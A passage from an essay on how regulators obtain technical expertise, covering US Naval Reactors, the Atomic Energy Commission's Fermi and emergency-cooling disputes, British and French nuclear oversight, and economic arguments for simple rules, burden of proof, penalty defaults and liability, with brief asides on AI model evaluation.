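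The programme therefore supports a weaker claim than its admirers often make. Headquarters has needed engineers who can tell which calculations to doubt, and a second team of designers to redo them, but it has not needed to reproduce every calculation itself. A regulator facing one commercial developer would have no such second team unless it paid for one.

### The safety record

By 2003 the programme had put 27 reactor designs into 210 ships. The ships had travelled 128 million miles, and their reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 5,400 years. In the study that Naval Reactors helped to verify, NASA reported these figures and also reported that there had never been a reactor accident.

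The programme's own staff also compile its yearly safety reports. The reports for 2025 include *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) and *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), both approved by the programme's director, Admiral W. J. Houston. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (2026) gives total exposures for every year since 1958. A long public series makes it harder to hide a bad year, but outsiders cannot check the figures without access to the underlying records.

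Some outside praise rests on the same material. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), which oversees safety at the energy department's weapons sites, called the programme a model and noted that its staff received much less radiation than department staff as a whole. A year later, the Board (2003) told the director that his office's reports and the NASA/Navy studies clearly demonstrated its commitment to protecting the public. The law exempts Naval Reactors from the Board's review, so the Board was not speaking as the programme's inspector.

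The GAO's evidence is more independent, because its staff had full access to the programme's records. They read over 1,700 of the more than 12,000 incident reports from nine training reactors on land, which had run for 247 reactor-years. They found no accident that had damaged fuel. In a typical incident, a student removed the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down. According to exposure records going back to 1967, nobody had exceeded the federal limit of 5 rem a year.

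It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the staff. Naval reactors are small, and the seven training reactors running in 1991 would together have produced less power than one typical commercial reactor. Designers also build naval reactors to survive combat, with large safety margins and slow responses that give operators time to correct a mistake. NASA observed that failures on its space shuttle were more likely to turn into catastrophes quickly.

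NASA (2002) first studied SUBSAFE, the Navy's scheme for preventing submarines from flooding. NASA then found that Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. In both Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme, the people responsible for delivering the product also settled most technical disputes about it. But for the rest of a submarine, a programme manager needs the agreement of a chief engineer outside the programme.

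The shuttle Columbia and its crew were lost five months before NASA published this comparison. Both programmes combined delivery with safety, yet one had a very good record while the other had lost two shuttles. Something else must explain the difference, and better-trained engineers are one of several possible explanations. NASA suggested SUBSAFE as a model for independent safety checks in its own programmes.

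### Who checks Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors writes the requirements, approves the designs, buys the equipment and decides whether the result is safe. Its engineers can form judgments independently of the contractors, but they are judging their own programme's work. They also trained at the same school, so they may share assumptions that internal dissent would not expose. Anyone overseeing Naval Reactors faces an expertise monopsony again, with the government programme replacing the firm.

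The director has to deliver reactors to the Navy and also settles disputes about their safety. According to NASA, the office can keep budgets and schedules from affecting safety because it manages its own projects. That depends heavily on the director. If he put the schedule ahead of safety, his staff could object, but only the few people above him could overrule or remove him.

The programme is exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, but has often asked for review anyway. Either the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, or the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed the early training reactors. The NRC later took over much of this work. By 2003 its staff and the advisory committee assessed every new class of naval reactor, and NASA reported that nobody else outside the programme independently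 assessed the plants' safety.

In these reviews, the NRC questioned some of the programme's conclusions. It objected that one training reactor did not meet certain criteria for releases of radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors had it modified. Another, in Idaho, did not directly meet the rules on where a reactor may be built. In the hypothetical accident that the rules describe, 15 per cent of its fission products would escape and people at the edge of the site would receive more than the permitted dose. The NRC decided that the reactor still met the intent of the rules because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good enough.

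The NRC could do this because it had learned about reactors by regulating a commercial industry with many plants, and its staff compared the Navy's designs with the latest commercial ones. The laboratories also learned from the NRC. Between January 1988 and August 1990, Bettis reviewed 360 NRC notices about commercial equipment and found 30 relevant to its own reactors. But experience of commercial plants is a better guide to how radiation would spread after an accident than to how a submarine's core behaves after years at sea. Where the Navy's technology has no commercial counterpart, reviewers have to rely more on what the programme tells them.

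The GAO had much less expertise of its own and used a single nuclear engineer to judge reactor safety. The engineer studied the designs and the NRC's earlier analyses of them. The GAO also consulted NRC officials, a former NRC chairman and the executive director of the advisory committee. It concluded that the training reactors were about as safe as the commercial rules required. One engineer could check parts of the safety argument for seven operating reactors, but could hardly have reproduced it.

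The GAO could work more independently on asbestos, because expertise in it is common. The manager who had run the GAO's own asbestos removal toured the sites and took 57 air samples, and a commercial laboratory found no significant amount of asbestos in any of them. In 1986, however, asbestos levels in the air had exceeded federal limits while Navy personnel were removing the material at a Knolls site. A five-member board from Naval Reactors blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Knolls then modelled its asbestos procedures on its radiation controls, which suggests that the programme's strictness about radiation had not automatically extended to other hazards.

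State inspectors also found groundwater pollution at Bettis without needing to understand reactors. In July 1990, Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation over the pollution, which was caused by the laboratory's past waste disposal.

The GAO also gathered information from insiders, writing to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors and offering to meet them on weekends or after work. In an earlier review, GAO (1980) looked into 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos dust. When one programme employs nearly all the specialists, its dissenters are among the few people who can tell an outsider where to look for problems.

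The programme inspects itself far more often than any outsider does. Its field offices at the two laboratories carried out 919 formal audits between January 1988 and December 1990. The GAO found that nearly all the faults recorded in the audit reports it read were minor, and took this as a sign of thoroughness. That seems fair for audits of whether people followed the requirements, but such audits are much less likely to reveal that a requirement is itself mistaken.

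### What another regulator could copy

Secrecy keeps naval reactor technology out of universities, which is part of the reason the programme has to train its own people. It also makes the programme harder to criticise. The GAO came across 11 classified documents that it thought should not be secret, including a report that a vending machine had given someone a mild shock. The programme's classifiers agreed about six of them. The GAO found no sign that officials were using secrecy to hide problems, but believed that secrecy had added to public mistrust. A regulator could interview recruits and run a school just as well without secrecy.

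The military career would be harder to replace. The Navy recruits and trains people on a scale no safety agency could match, and its nuclear schools were taking about 3,000 students a year in 2003. Headquarters can choose from young officers the Navy has already selected, and can count on keeping them for five years. A civilian agency could ask for a similar commitment in return for training, but it would have to find its own recruits. It would also have no fleet where future inspectors could learn to operate the equipment. Rank matters less, because the order allows a civilian director and many of the engineers become civil servants.

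The programme depends most on the government being its only customer. Because the government pays for the reactors and owns the laboratories, Naval Reactors can order one laboratory to review the other's work and put 70 of its own people on each site. It can also offer contractors a fee that does not reward speed. The FAA does not buy the airliners it certifies, so it has none of these powers. Hiring 300 excellent engineers would help the FAA check Boeing's work, but would not give the agency a second design team or change what a delay costs Boeing.

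Slow change also helps. The programme avoids changing an existing design without a clear benefit, and by 2003 its requirements had built up over more than 50 years. An engineer who learns one type of plant can therefore stay useful for a long time. In a field where the technology changes every year, government specialists would have to return to design work much more often, and someone would have to provide it.

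A regulator without the Navy's money could still borrow some of its methods. It could put the people who write its rules on inspection teams, as Naval Reactors does, so that they see how the rules work in practice. It could also send its best people to run its offices at the firm and then promote them. With the right legal powers, it could require the firm to attach its engineers' dissents to every major proposal, so that the regulator's staff could see which calculations those engineers doubted.

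## The case for specialists outside both firm and regulator: early nuclear power

Unlike Naval Reactors, a civilian regulator has no second laboratory to call on unless somebody pays for a body of specialists that belongs to neither the regulator nor the firm. That body might be a committee of professors and engineers who meet a few times a year, a national laboratory, or a technical support organisation, which supplies a regulator with research, calculations and safety reviews.

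Supporters say that specialists in a body outside both the firm and the regulator keep their knowledge current because they work on experiments and computer models instead of licence applications. The body can also get help from people who would never become inspectors, such as a professor of reactor physics who may be willing to work for the government 20 days a year but not full time.

They also want to separate two questions that officials tend to treat as one: how dangerous a project is, and whether its benefits justify the danger. If specialists publish their answer to the first, everyone can see when officials have approved a project whose safety the specialists would not vouch for.

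### A commission that built reactors and licensed them

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to license it. Some members of Congress had considered giving these jobs to two agencies. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) says one reason for having a single agency was that two would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, but they say it did not restrict their conclusions.

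Harold Price, the lawyer who ran the AEC's licensing division, told the commissioners that the division needed some technical competence to understand what applicants and the AEC's other divisions were saying. When the hazards evaluation staff joined his division in 1955, it consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year it had 14 professionals, but it still couldn't do its own research. It relied on the applicants, the AEC's reactor development division and an outside committee for most of its information.

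An applicant first discussed the design informally with the staff and the committee, often for months. It then filed an application describing the reactor, the site, the possible accidents and the safeguards against them. Price's staff and the committee reviewed it separately, and Price made a recommendation to the five commissioners. If they approved, the applicant received a construction permit. It needed a second approval, an operating licence, before it could load fuel.

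### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The committee began in 1947, when the AEC asked a group of leading scientists under the physicist Edward Teller to review the safety of the government's own reactors. Teller's friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In 1953 it merged with a second committee, on reactor sites, and became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

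Teller's committee could not learn from accidents as car makers had, because one bad reactor accident might endanger a city. It asked reactor designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse accident that was still plausible, and if it succeeded, it judged the designers' analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, and resigned after one meeting.

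This method required knowledge and imagination but little equipment, so it suited part-time members with jobs elsewhere. They could ask hard questions and check much of an applicant's reasoning, but they had limited time and could not run experiments. The committee met 20 times in its first six years, then seven times in about a year once private companies began to plan reactors.

The committee was also not fully separate from the staff. In 1956 the AEC hired its chairman, Rogers McCullough, who was on leave from the Monsanto Chemical Company, as Price's deputy for hazards evaluation. He stayed on as chairman, which worried some members. For about a year, he both oversaw the staff's review of each reactor and led the committee that was supposed to review it independently.

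### The Fermi reactor permit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit. They planned to name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The reactor was a fast breeder, which makes at least as much new fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium would carry heat away from the core, and sodium can burn or explode when it meets air or water.

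The committee worried most about how the reactor would behave as it heated up. In a safe design, the chain reaction weakens as the temperature rises, which tends to stabilize the reactor. The chain reaction in a much smaller AEC experimental breeder in Idaho had instead grown stronger under some conditions. During a test in November 1955, part of that reactor's core melted within two seconds. The operators had thought a meltdown was possible, but somebody misunderstood an order and shut the reactor down too slowly.

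The committee had some experimental evidence from the AEC's own laboratory. David Okrent, a specialist from the Argonne National Laboratory, explained the Idaho experiments to a subcommittee and to the company. The company's consultants presented their calculations of possible accidents, but they had not yet worked out how much energy two of the three worst cases would release.

On 6 June 1956 the committee reported that too little was known to assure the AEC that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public, though it did not say the reactor was unsafe. It asked for experiments on the temperature problem and studies of whether the building could contain a meltdown. It also asked the AEC to speed up work on a second, larger experimental breeder, which was not due to run until 1959.

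The letter was unanimous and did not show how much opinions varied. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee, later told the staff he was about 95 per cent confident that the experiments would give the committee the assurance it wanted, but he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 per cent. He also said the strongest argument against a licence was the lack of a prototype. New technology always produced surprises, he wrote, and a trivial detail could turn out to matter for safety.

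Price's staff agreed with the committee about the problems but were more optimistic about solving them in time. The company promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, on condition that the company solved the problems before the AEC issued a final operating licence. One of the three, Harold Vance, acknowledged that the AEC would not normally issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay an important programme.

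This decision has a reasonable defence. Brooks himself thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident was acceptable. A construction permit also exposed nobody to radiation. But in June, before the commission had decided anything, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. And refusing an operating licence would be harder once the company had spent millions of dollars on construction.

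The AEC also tried to keep the committee's letter secret. The dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, read its conclusions aloud at a hearing. When Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, asked for the full text, the AEC would send it only with a request for confidentiality, and his committee returned it. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, although Price had given the company a copy in June. The AEC released it in October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit.

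The unions won in the court of appeals in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in 1961. It held that the AEC could postpone a definitive finding on safety until the operating licence, and it did not judge whether the reactor was safe. In a dissent, Justice William Douglas warned that by then the momentum would favour the applicant. The courts could decide whether the AEC had followed the law, but they had no specialists to check its technical judgment.

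The reactor got its operating licence. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public. The cause was much closer to the trivial detail Brooks had feared than to the temperature problem that had taken up most of the committee's letter. Outside experts were right that nobody knew enough, but they could not have predicted this particular failure.

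### What Congress changed, and what a laboratory could add

Price opposed publishing the committee's reports because he thought its members would write less candidly and the public would misread documents that technical people had written for each other. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that good people would refuse to serve. In 1957 Congress nevertheless made the committee permanent by law, required it to review every power reactor and publish its report, and required a public hearing on each application.

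The committee survived publication and had reached its 161st meeting by September 1973. This is better evidence against Libby's fear than against Price's, because readers cannot tell from a published letter what its authors chose to leave out.

Anderson also asked the AEC in 1956 how much damage a reactor accident could do. The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which a group of universities ran under an AEC contract. Brookhaven's team imagined a reactor about 30 miles from a large city that released half its radioactive products. They estimated that in the worst weather this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion of damage. The AEC passed the study to Congress in March 1957, although it was trying to promote the industry.

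A laboratory under contract to the AEC could therefore produce an alarming figure without help from the firms. But the AEC probably had little choice about releasing it, since Congress had asked for it. The team had less success estimating how likely such an accident was, a question that no specialist could answer, inside or outside the regulator. Some experts refused to give a number, and the others' estimates ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor each year. Mazuzan and Walker quote the study's warning that these figures had no demonstrable basis in fact.

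### The emergency cooling hearings

The most serious conflict between the AEC and its outside specialists concerned ordinary water-cooled reactors. If a large cooling pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt unless an emergency system floods the core in time. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering large plants that depended on these emergency systems, and nobody had tested such a system at full scale.

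In a series of small experiments in Idaho, about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed around the simulated core and out through the broken pipe. The tests showed that the AEC could not be confident in the calculations predicting that the emergency systems would work. They did not prove that the systems would fail, because the apparatus differed from a real reactor in ways that may have exaggerated the problem.

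The AEC wanted to settle the matter quickly and quietly. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for judging the systems, which took effect at once. Opponents of nuclear power then attacked the rules at hearings on individual plants, so the AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972. Its sessions took up about six months in total, spread over 18 months.

One of the main opponents was the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small Boston-area group. Its members had visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the reactor testing station in Idaho, where the AEC paid engineers to study this kind of accident. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) quotes testimony by Daniel Ford, who represented the group. He said its members initially had no idea that anyone inside the nuclear community shared their doubts. They were surprised to find that people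 at both sites thought much as they did, and surprised again, once the hearing was under way, by how many of those people disagreed with the AEC's position.

Ford was the AEC's opponent, so he had reason to stress how many engineers agreed with him. But his account also shows that the AEC's critics learned of the engineers' doubts by visiting them, and that the public learned of those doubts when the engineers had to answer questions under oath, even though the AEC owned both sites and paid for the research. The engineers' funding came through the AEC's reactor development division, whose main job was to get reactors built and which did not want pessimistic reports.

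The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took part more formally. Its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) followed a review of proposed changes to the rules. In October of that year the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) filed sworn answers to written questions from the groups opposing the AEC. This was a large change from 1956, when the AEC tried to keep a single letter from the committee away from a senator.

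In December 1973 the AEC issued stricter rules. They lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and limited how much of the metal could corrode. The critics had wanted much more. The AEC also refused a request to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The laboratory engineers helped to change the rule, but only after somebody else had called them to testify.

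### The split of 1974

In 1956 Price and the AEC's general counsel argued to the commissioners against a separate regulator. They said good engineers would not join one because they wanted to work alongside the people developing the technology. They also said it would lose daily contact with the AEC's physicists, metallurgists and laboratories. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff further from its developers by having the regulatory staff's director report directly to the commissioners, but both groups stayed in one agency.

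Congress finally divided the AEC in 1974 through the Energy Reorganization Act, which created the NRC (Walker and Wellock, 2024, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024*). Another new agency took over reactor development and the laboratories. Most of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC's regulatory staff. They had the same knowledge and did much the same work, but they no longer shared an employer with the people promoting reactors.

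A separate regulator was easier to staff in 1974 than it would have been in 1954. In 1954 the government's programme employed nearly all the specialists, so a new regulator would have had to take people from it. By 1974 manufacturers, utilities and universities also employed thousands of specialists, and the AEC had built up a large regulatory staff. A government that wants an independent regulator may therefore do better to build up the regulator's staff inside the existing agency first, although in the United States this meant having a regulator with divided aims for 20 years.

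In the split, Congress gave the NRC a research office but no national laboratories of its own. The office could pay for experiments and computer models, but it bought much of this work from laboratories that belonged to the agency developing reactors. The NRC could now choose the research questions and receive the answers directly, though it still depended on people who also worked for somebody else.

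### Britain leaves its experts outside the law

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms. The Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, ran the site and employed most of the country's reactor specialists.

Parliament responded to the accident at one of the Authority's reactors with the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, and the government set up an inspectorate to license reactors under it. The Act did not apply to the Authority, so the inspectorate could not license the Authority's own reactors. Parliament kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 1965. *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*, a section of the new Act, provided that "no person other than the Authority" could install or operate a reactor without a licensed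 site.

The formal argument for this was that the 1954 Act that created the Authority already required it to prevent radiation from its sites from hurting anyone. The official reviews after the fire also concentrated on strengthening the Authority's own safety staff. A practical difficulty was that the Authority was short of experienced people, and an inspectorate able to check its work would have had to recruit many of them.

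That makes the exemption understandable but not safe. An organisation whose legal duty gives it a reason to be careful still needs someone to notice its mistakes. The inspectors oversaw the electricity boards' power stations, while the people who knew most about reactors answered mainly to themselves. The government did not end the exemption until 1990, when the inspectorate had three decades of experience.

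### France separates its experts, then merges them

France's specialists also started out inside the organisation that developed reactors. In 1976 the French atomic energy commission (CEA) set up an internal institute for protection and safety. The institute advised the ministry officials who regulated nuclear plants, including the CEA's. In 2002 it left the CEA and became part of a separate public body, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN). The regulator, ASN, became independent of the ministries in 2006.

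For nearly two decades, France had something close to the arrangement that supporters of outside expertise want. A power company sent its safety case to the regulator, ASN, which asked a separate institute, IRSN, to assess it. IRSN's engineers questioned the company, ran their own calculations and gave ASN an opinion before it made its decision. IRSN had about 1,700 staff and ASN about 500, so most of the specialists worked outside the regulator. A 2015 law provided for IRSN's opinions to be published, which let anyone compare them with ASN's decisions.

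In February 2023 the government proposed to merge the two. It was planning to build new reactors and run old ones for longer, and argued that a single body would make decisions more smoothly and use scarce specialists better. Supporters added that a regulator with its own experts would have more authority in disputes with power companies. Japan's new regulator had similarly absorbed its technical support organisation in 2014.

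Unions at IRSN led the opposition. They said the existing system worked, and that reorganising it just as the workload grew would cause delays of its own. They also feared that managers facing a deadline for a decision would pressure the experts, and that urgent cases would take people away from long-term research. The National Assembly rejected the plan in 2023, but Parliament passed a new version in 2024. The merged authority, ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025.

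The law tries to keep some of the old separation by distinguishing the staff who assess a case from those who prepare the decision, and by requiring the authority to publish expert assessments. The separation still depends heavily on the authority's internal rules, which its leaders write. Under the old system, IRSN had its own management and budget when it disagreed with ASN, whereas staff on both sides of a disagreement now report to the same management.

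ASNR opened on schedule, but it has operated for less than two years, which is too short to settle the dispute. The last general review of France's oldest large reactors took several years, so the merged body has had little time to complete a comparable case. Faster decisions alone would not show that the merger had worked, because weaker questioning would also speed them up. A better sign would be published assessments that still sometimes differ from the authority's decisions.

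### What an outside body needs

An outside body needs money that neither the firm nor the promoters of the technology can take away after an unwelcome finding. The American laboratories had no such funding in 1972. One solution is a levy that the state collects from operators, which IRSN received alongside its public grant. Paying through the regulator is simpler and also protects the body from the firm, but it lets the regulator discourage advice that would embarrass it.

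An outside body also needs some research tools of its own. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards knew which experiment would settle its doubts about the Fermi reactor, but the AEC controlled the experimental breeder and its timetable. Computer models are cheaper than reactors, and a body that writes its own can reproduce many of a firm's calculations, but it still has to test the models against measurements. Even IRSN ran some of its most important fuel experiments in a reactor that the CEA operated. If the body cannot afford to own the equipment outright, it needs a guaranteed right to use it and to choose the tests.

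The **right to publish** is the easiest to grant, and the American record suggests that it matters a great deal. The AEC issued the Fermi permit over its committee's doubts while the committee's letter was confidential. Had the letter been public, the AEC might still have issued the permit, but it would have had to explain why. Publication should cover disagreements among the experts too, since the commissioners learned more from the spread between 50 and 95 per cent in Brooks's account than from the unanimous letter. Some design details may have to stay secret, but the experts' conclusion and their confidence in it rarely do.

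When one firm employs nearly all the experts, outside specialists struggle most to find a second client. The professors on the American committee could risk annoying the AEC because their universities employed them, and a laboratory that works for several governments can survive losing one. But if only one firm builds the technology, that firm is the other customer most likely to want the laboratory's skills. Evaluators of AI models face a version of this problem. The state can supply a different client, such as a legislature, another ministry or a foreign regulator, or guarantee the specialist body's budget for long enough that losing a client would not close it.

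## The case for rules that ask less of the regulator's judgment

Designees, government engineers and outside laboratories all bring specialist knowledge to the regulator. Some economists and lawyers doubt that a regulator can ever know as much as the firm. They prefer rules, such as a cap on the size of a bank, that officials can enforce without understanding the technology in detail.

Much of the argument comes from finance after the 2008 crisis. In Project Syndicate's *Ending the Financial Arms Race*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff describes an arms race that underfunded agencies cannot win, and concludes that governments should change the nature of the contest. Making officials more honest or more independent would not be enough. Mark Calabria, then at the Cato Institute, argues in ProMarket that shielding regulators from political pressure produces good policy only if the right policy is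 obvious and somebody is blocking it. He puts simplicity first among the remedies, because complexity makes regulators depend on the industry to explain the issue.

Simple rules may also be more accurate. A complicated bank rule weights each asset by its estimated risk, often using the bank's own model, while a simple one limits total borrowing to a fixed multiple of the bank's capital. Kwak (2012), discussing the views of Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, says risk models stop working when they are too complex for the available data. Smarter staff could not fix this, because they would have the same few bank failures to learn from. Kwak also warns that giving supervisors more discretion would increase the risk of capture and the rewards from it.

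### McCarty's model

The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a formal model of the problem. He began from the debate over bank reform in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013) and developed the argument in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017).

In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself, and it knows far more than anyone else about what different policies would do. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's self-regulation.

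McCarty finds that outcomes move towards what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex. He also finds that the firm invests less in self-regulation when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book containing the earlier version, that the legislature may therefore prefer an agency that sympathises with the firm.

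An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a plant earns its owner £20 million a year. The owner could spend £6 million a year studying how the plant fails, which would save £10 million in breakdowns. The study would also reveal safety measures that help the public but earn the owner nothing. A strict agency that saw the study would order all of them, which would cost the owner £8 million. A sympathetic agency would order only the best value ones, which would cost £3 million. Without the study, neither agency could tell which measures would help, and the plant would keep running as it does now.

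| Legislature's choice | Owner's gain from doing the study (£m a year) | Does the owner do it? | Net benefit to the public (£m a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the owner alone | 10 − 6 = 4 | Yes | 3 |
| Delegate to a sympathetic agency | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | Yes | 8 |
| Delegate to a strict agency | 10 − 6 − 8 = −4 | No | −5 |
| Ban the plant | None | No | 0 |

The strict agency would be worth £11 million to the public if it saw a study, but it never does. A legislature with only a strict agency available does better not to delegate. If the plant becomes so complex that the sympathetic agency can understand the study only half the time, the public's expected benefit falls to £5.5 million, halfway to what the public would get if the owner were unsupervised.

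A ban becomes the best choice if the plant is dangerous enough. If the plant caused another £10 million of expected harm whenever it ran, even the sympathetic agency would leave the public £2 million a year worse off than a ban would. The legislature needs a rough idea of the harm to see this, but not knowledge of how the plant works.

According to Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, McCarty himself concludes that relying on industry can sometimes serve the public better than either banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. They add that complexity doesn't always trap regulators, and give American drugs as a case where the information regulation produces outweighs the problem.

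Wallach objects to the assumptions that enough spending will always reveal what a policy would do and that the firm fully understands the harm it causes. The model's results depend on both. The Fermi reactor supports his doubts, since neither the company nor its critics predicted the loose plate that caused the fuel to melt. But if the firm is also ignorant, a regulator gains less by borrowing its experts, so the objection weakens the model more than it weakens the case for simple rules.

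### Limits on size or activity

After 2008, some reformers wanted to break up large banks, separate investment banking from ordinary lending, restrict the products that banks could sell, and tax financial transactions. McCarty recounts that Congress mostly chose to strengthen the agencies instead. Enforcing one of the rejected limits would have required accountants to measure the bank and lawyers to stop it from hiding assets elsewhere, but far fewer people able to judge its trading models.

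Early nuclear power had an even simpler limit. In 1950 Edward Teller's reactor safety committee proposed a formula for how far a reactor should be from the public:

R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. An official could apply the rule with a map and the power rating. It also gave some protection against accidents nobody had imagined, because distance reduces the number of people exposed whatever goes wrong inside the plant.

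The formula was crude, however, because it required the same distance for a reactor in a strong containment building as for one with no containment. A 3-million-kilowatt plant would have needed 17 miles. Developers wanted the AEC to accept safety equipment in place of distance, and it did. Its staff then had to judge whether the building would hold, and later whether emergency cooling would stop the fuel from melting through it. That second question led to the 1972 hearings.

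A size limit can also miss a dangerous bank. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically faced stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion at the end of 2022, was below the new threshold when it failed the following March. A limit on total borrowing treats a government bond like a risky loan, which gives the bank a reason to choose the loan.

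Supporters can accept all this and still prefer a limit, because the alternative may be a regulator that approves what it does not understand. Their case is good where the measured quantity largely determines the possible harm, as distance does for radiation, but weaker where size is only a rough sign of danger. Anyone who sets a threshold based on the computing power used to train an AI model has to ask how closely that quantity tracks the possible harm.

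### Making the firm prove safety

If the firm bears the burden of proof, it may not proceed until it has shown that its product is safe. The regulator can then refuse because the evidence is inadequate, without having to find the flaw. In the plant example, this reverses the result for the strict agency. If the plant cannot open without a study, the owner earns nothing without one and 20 + 10 − 6 − 8 = £16 million with one, so the owner does the study and the public gets its £11 million.

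American drug regulation comes closest to this. A manufacturer has to test a new drug in controlled trials before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the results. Its reviewers need to understand medicine and statistics, as many people outside the company do, but they don't need to be able to invent the drug.

How strict a reviewer is affects the quality of the evidence a company produces. Tai (2025) imagines Congress reviewing drugs directly. A company could then produce evidence just good enough for members who wanted new treatments for their constituents. The FDA might demand more, so Congress could get better information by leaving the decision to the FDA or by making the company deal only with the FDA. A burden of proof therefore requires someone who can recognise weak evidence and is willing to reject it.

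Requiring the firm to prove safety saves the regulator much less expertise when the danger is a rare accident. A drug company can test its product on thousands of patients, but a reactor company can't run a reactor long enough to show that it melts down less than once in 100,000 years. It has to submit calculations instead, and somebody has to check them. Aircraft makers already have to show that their designs comply with the rules, yet the FAA has relied on delegated certification to decide whether they have done so.

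Officials must also be willing to enforce the default. Under a strict burden of proof, the advisory committee's doubts in 1956 would have been enough to refuse the Fermi reactor a construction permit, but the commissioners granted one.

### Penalty defaults

A penalty default is a rule that the firm dislikes and can escape only by producing information. It has to be unpleasant enough that the firm would rather explain what a better rule would look like, but it need not be the best policy.

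In *Harnessing Industry Influence* (2016), Tai examines a version in which a harsh rule, which lawyers call a "hammer", takes effect if the regulator has not issued its own by a deadline. Congress used hammers in its 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law, which banned companies from disposing of various untreated wastes on land after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards first. Firms often gain from delaying a rule, but here delay could lose them a cheap way to dispose of waste. Tai finds that this approach drew more information from industry and produced a final policy further from what industry wanted.

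He reports the same pattern at the two American agencies that regulate securities and futures trading. He uses the case of the futures regulator under Gary Gensler to suggest that a president could create a similar starting bias by appointing a leader who is sceptical of the industry. Three cases cannot rule out other explanations. For example, public anger at an industry may have produced both the tougher starting point and the tougher result.

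Tai and McCarty disagree about what makes a firm reveal what it knows. In McCarty's model, a firm invests more when it expects friendly treatment. Reiss (2012) likewise argues that industry has more incentive to give information to a friendly regulator. Tai thinks firms produce information to make policy friendlier than it would otherwise be, so they have more to gain when policy starts out harsher. The plant example suggests that both can be right, because a strict agency discourages the study if the plant can run without one but gets the study if the plant can't.

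With this method, the regulator doesn't need the expertise to design the right rule from scratch. According to Tai, the public can get much of the benefit even if nobody can set the starting bias precisely. In a response to Tai's article, Wagner (2016) agrees that such a bias encourages firms to share information and analysis. But the regulator still has to notice when a disclosure is selective. A firm can send 10,000 pages that satisfy the letter of the rule but leave out the one test that went badly. Penalties for concealment help if somebody eventually discovers it.

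### Liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so neither a regulator nor a court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. The firm, which knows most about the technology, compares the cost of each precaution with the damages that precaution might prevent. Courts still need experts to establish what caused the harm, which can be hard when a cancer appears 20 years after a leak.

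A firm's incentive to prevent harm weakens when the harm could exceed its assets. Suppose a firm worth £1 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £10 billion accident. The expected harm is £10 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is £1 million a year. It would turn down a precaution costing £3 million a year that removed the danger.

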